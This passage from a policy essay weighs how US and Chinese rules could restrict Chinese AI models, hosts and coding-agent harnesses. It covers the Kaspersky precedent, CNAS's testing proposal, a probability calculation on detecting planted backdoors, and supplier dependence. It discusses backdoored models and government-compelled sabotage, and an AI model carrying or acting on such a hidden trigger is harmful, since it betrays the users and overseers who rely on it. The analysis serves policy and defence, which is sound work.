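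Telling Airbnb's guests only "we use Qwen" could mislead them, because they might reasonably assume that Alibaba reads their messages. A notice naming the developer, the host and the maker of the harness would be more useful and hardly any longer. Guests don't need a test result to understand which company receives their messages, though CNAS's argument that labels would be meaningless without published tests does hold for trained-in behaviour.

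### Two precedents at the Commerce Department

Government purchasing rules don't affect a private company that sells nothing to the government. The Commerce Department has a broader power, dating from a May 2019 executive order. It can prohibit or set conditions on deals in information and communications technology if the supplier is under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction and the risk to the United States is unacceptable. CNAS suggests two precedents for applying this power to AI.

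In June 2024, the US Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. The decision didn't depend on the quality of the software. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September, but people who kept using the software faced no penalty.

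The connected vehicles rule of January 2025 covers a class of products instead of a single company. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and for connecting cars to outside networks, starting with model year 2027. It also bans the hardware for those connections, starting with model year 2030. Carmakers must investigate their suppliers and declare that they comply.

The table shows how each approach could apply to AI. The companies are examples, and the department has not announced either kind of action against them.

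| Supplier | Order against one company | Rule for a class of product |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Bans deals with Moonshot, including a licence that lets an American cloud sell Kimi K3 | Bans Chinese-trained weights in particular uses, such as agents that control power stations |
| Host | Stops Alibaba's cloud from running any model for American customers | Bans inference for Americans by any company that Beijing can compel, wherever its servers are |
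| Harness maker | Stops ByteDance from distributing or updating Trae | Bans Chinese agents that read files and run commands, even if they use an American model |

The reasoning in the Kaspersky case applies closely to coding agents. Like Kaspersky's antivirus software, a coding agent runs on the user's computer with broad permissions, and its maker can change it at any time. The reasoning also applies to a host, which reads every prompt and can receive a government order at any time during the contract. It applies less well to model weights, because the developer can't control a copy after someone downloads it.

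A ban on downloaded weights would also be harder to enforce than the ban on Kaspersky. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the department could end most use of Kaspersky without punishing its users. But a hospital that runs K3 on its own servers would notice no change if Moonshot disappeared. The department could try to forbid the use of downloaded weights, but nobody has a list of the copies. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, concludes that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce.

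A rule for a class of product could cover weights inside American products, because the seller would have to check where they came from. Regulators would need to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. The vehicle rule partly avoids this question by exempting most open-source software, as well as software written before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese or Russian company maintains or changes it afterwards. The second exemption treats software as less dangerous when its maker can no longer change it. This is also the main way downloaded weights differ from a model on a remote host, which the host can still change. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read old source code but can't read weights in the same way.

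CNAS says the department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or from sending traffic to Chinese servers. Blocking traffic to China would keep prompts away from Chinese hosts, which American hosting already does for most customers. If the department banned only American hosting, a company that still wanted K3 and couldn't afford two servers might send its prompts to Moonshot instead.

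### China's rules for AI services and exports

China also regulates AI by layer. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must pass a security assessment, including the 2,000-question test that CEIAS described. The technical standard for these assessments requires a company that builds on someone else's base model to choose one registered with the authorities. In practice, this works as an origin rule, because American developers generally have not registered their models.

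China's measures target content that threatens the state or social order, and the company offering the service has the duty to prevent it. That company could filter answers on its own servers, but developers also train the required behaviour into the weights, which are then distributed abroad. The measures don't cover services offered only outside the mainland, so an American company that downloads Qwen has no duty to follow them, though the model may still behave as they require.

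China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

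Under the draft, a German company could send its prompts to a restricted model in China without an export licence, but the developer would need one to install the same model in Frankfurt. The rules would therefore favour the arrangement in which a Chinese host reads the foreign customer's data. They would also make the customer more likely to lose access, since Beijing could more easily cut off a service in China than a copy in Germany. People would keep any weights they had already downloaded.

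### Exclude, test first or leave open weights alone?

Booz Allen and the House chairmen want to exclude Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure because of their origin. CNAS argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It wants the government to test Chinese models, turn the results into standards for every model, and use both the results and the standards to justify restrictions. The standards would apply mainly to cloud companies, coding platforms, harness makers and software vendors, so the CNAS proposal, unlike most of the others, addresses the harness separately.

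The standards could start as voluntary guidance and later become a condition of government contracts, as a NIST document on protecting sensitive information did. Testing also needs money. Congress gave NIST $10 million for 2026 to evaluate Chinese models, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), while CNAS estimates that a robust programme at CAISI would cost about $60 million a year. Delays in sharing results are another obstacle. The article's author, then at the State Department, saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

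CNAS is too optimistic about what the tests would show. It lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, and proposes to treat any model that meets the standards as safe. Researchers can measure how often known attacks succeed against a model or how often it repeats official slogans, but no current method can show that a large model has no backdoor.

Opponents of restrictions cite the benefits of open-weight models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked Congress to preserve access to them and argues that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Uko reports that critics warn a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks people should use excellent open-source models, though his company sells the chips that run them.

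This position is compatible with strict rules for hosts and harnesses. Open weights allow an American hospital to use a Chinese model without a Chinese host. Someone who wants to protect that option could also support a ban on sending patients' records to servers in China.

### The case for judging the maker

The best argument for origin rules is that testing can't reliably show what a model will do, so buyers have to consider who could have forced its maker to change it. Chinese companies have little ability to refuse their government, and a backdoor might stay hidden until a crisis. Buyers give something up every year by excluding the model, but a backdoor in a weapons system could do enormous damage.

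A simple calculation shows why this argument has force. Let π be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a planted backdoor, and let d be the chance that a test would find it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean result is:

P(backdoor | clean test) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

A developer's origin matters more when tests detect fewer backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that π is 1% for a developer under pressure from a hostile government and 0.1% for one that isn't. If the test finds only 5% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the first figure to 0.95%, so the buyer still knows little more than where the developer is based. If the test finds 90%, the figure falls to about 0.1%, the same as for an untested model from the other developer.

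However, a buyer can learn little from a model's origin about the risk of poisoning or hijacking by outsiders. Nobody knows the true value of π, and the studies covered here found no confirmed case of a major Chinese developer planting a backdoor. The buyer can also limit what a backdoor could steal by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. And a model's label can hide its origin, as Composer 2's did, so without reliable provenance records, an origin rule would mostly catch companies that disclose the origin honestly.

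The argument applies to any pair of countries, not just those that include China. A German ministry that reasoned this way would have to ask what the US government could make an American developer do, though it might decide that American courts make secret sabotage much less likely.

A rule restricting model weights by country of origin seems justified where an agent could do irreversible damage before anyone checks its actions and a comparable model is available from a more trusted country. Military systems and power grids are plausible examples. Such a rule is much harder to justify for software that summarises Airbnb's support calls. CNAS objects that the boundary between sensitive and ordinary uses can shift, since code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. That is a good reason for the contractor to review all the code it buys, whichever model wrote it.

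The argument is stronger for hosts and harnesses, although its supporters mostly apply it to weights. A government can compel a host or harness maker to act after the customer has finished testing, and can choose which customer to target and when. Earlier testing can't rule that out, so the buyer has little choice but to ask who controls the company.

### Dependence on a supplier

The House chairmen also warn about dependence on Chinese open-weight models, an argument that would hold even if none of the models had backdoors. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of using cheap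 exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence.

This is broader than a single customer losing access. A company that downloads the cheapest good model is behaving sensibly and can keep its copy. But if thousands of companies do the same, American developers of open models may earn too little to continue. The Chinese developers could then raise prices, tighten their licences or stop publishing new weights, leaving customers with old models and few alternatives. A single buyer can't prevent this through its choice of host or harness.

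The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a radio means sending someone up a tower, while a company can often replace a model by changing the address its software calls and testing the result. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash told the committees it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. Menlo Ventures found that open models made up only 4% of American companies' spending on models, which suggests that their dependence is still limited, though that figure understates use.

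On the other hand, the chairmen are right that models can be harder to trace than equipment. A carrier can count its Huawei radios, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains Kimi. The committees also found that the best American open model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

If dependence is the problem, the most direct remedy is a good alternative. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department support the adoption of American open models and identify what holds them back. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). A ban on Chinese models would also create demand for American ones, but companies would pay more or use worse models until the American models caught up. Neither policy would help Brazil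 or Germany much, since replacing Chinese models with American ones would only change which country they depend on.
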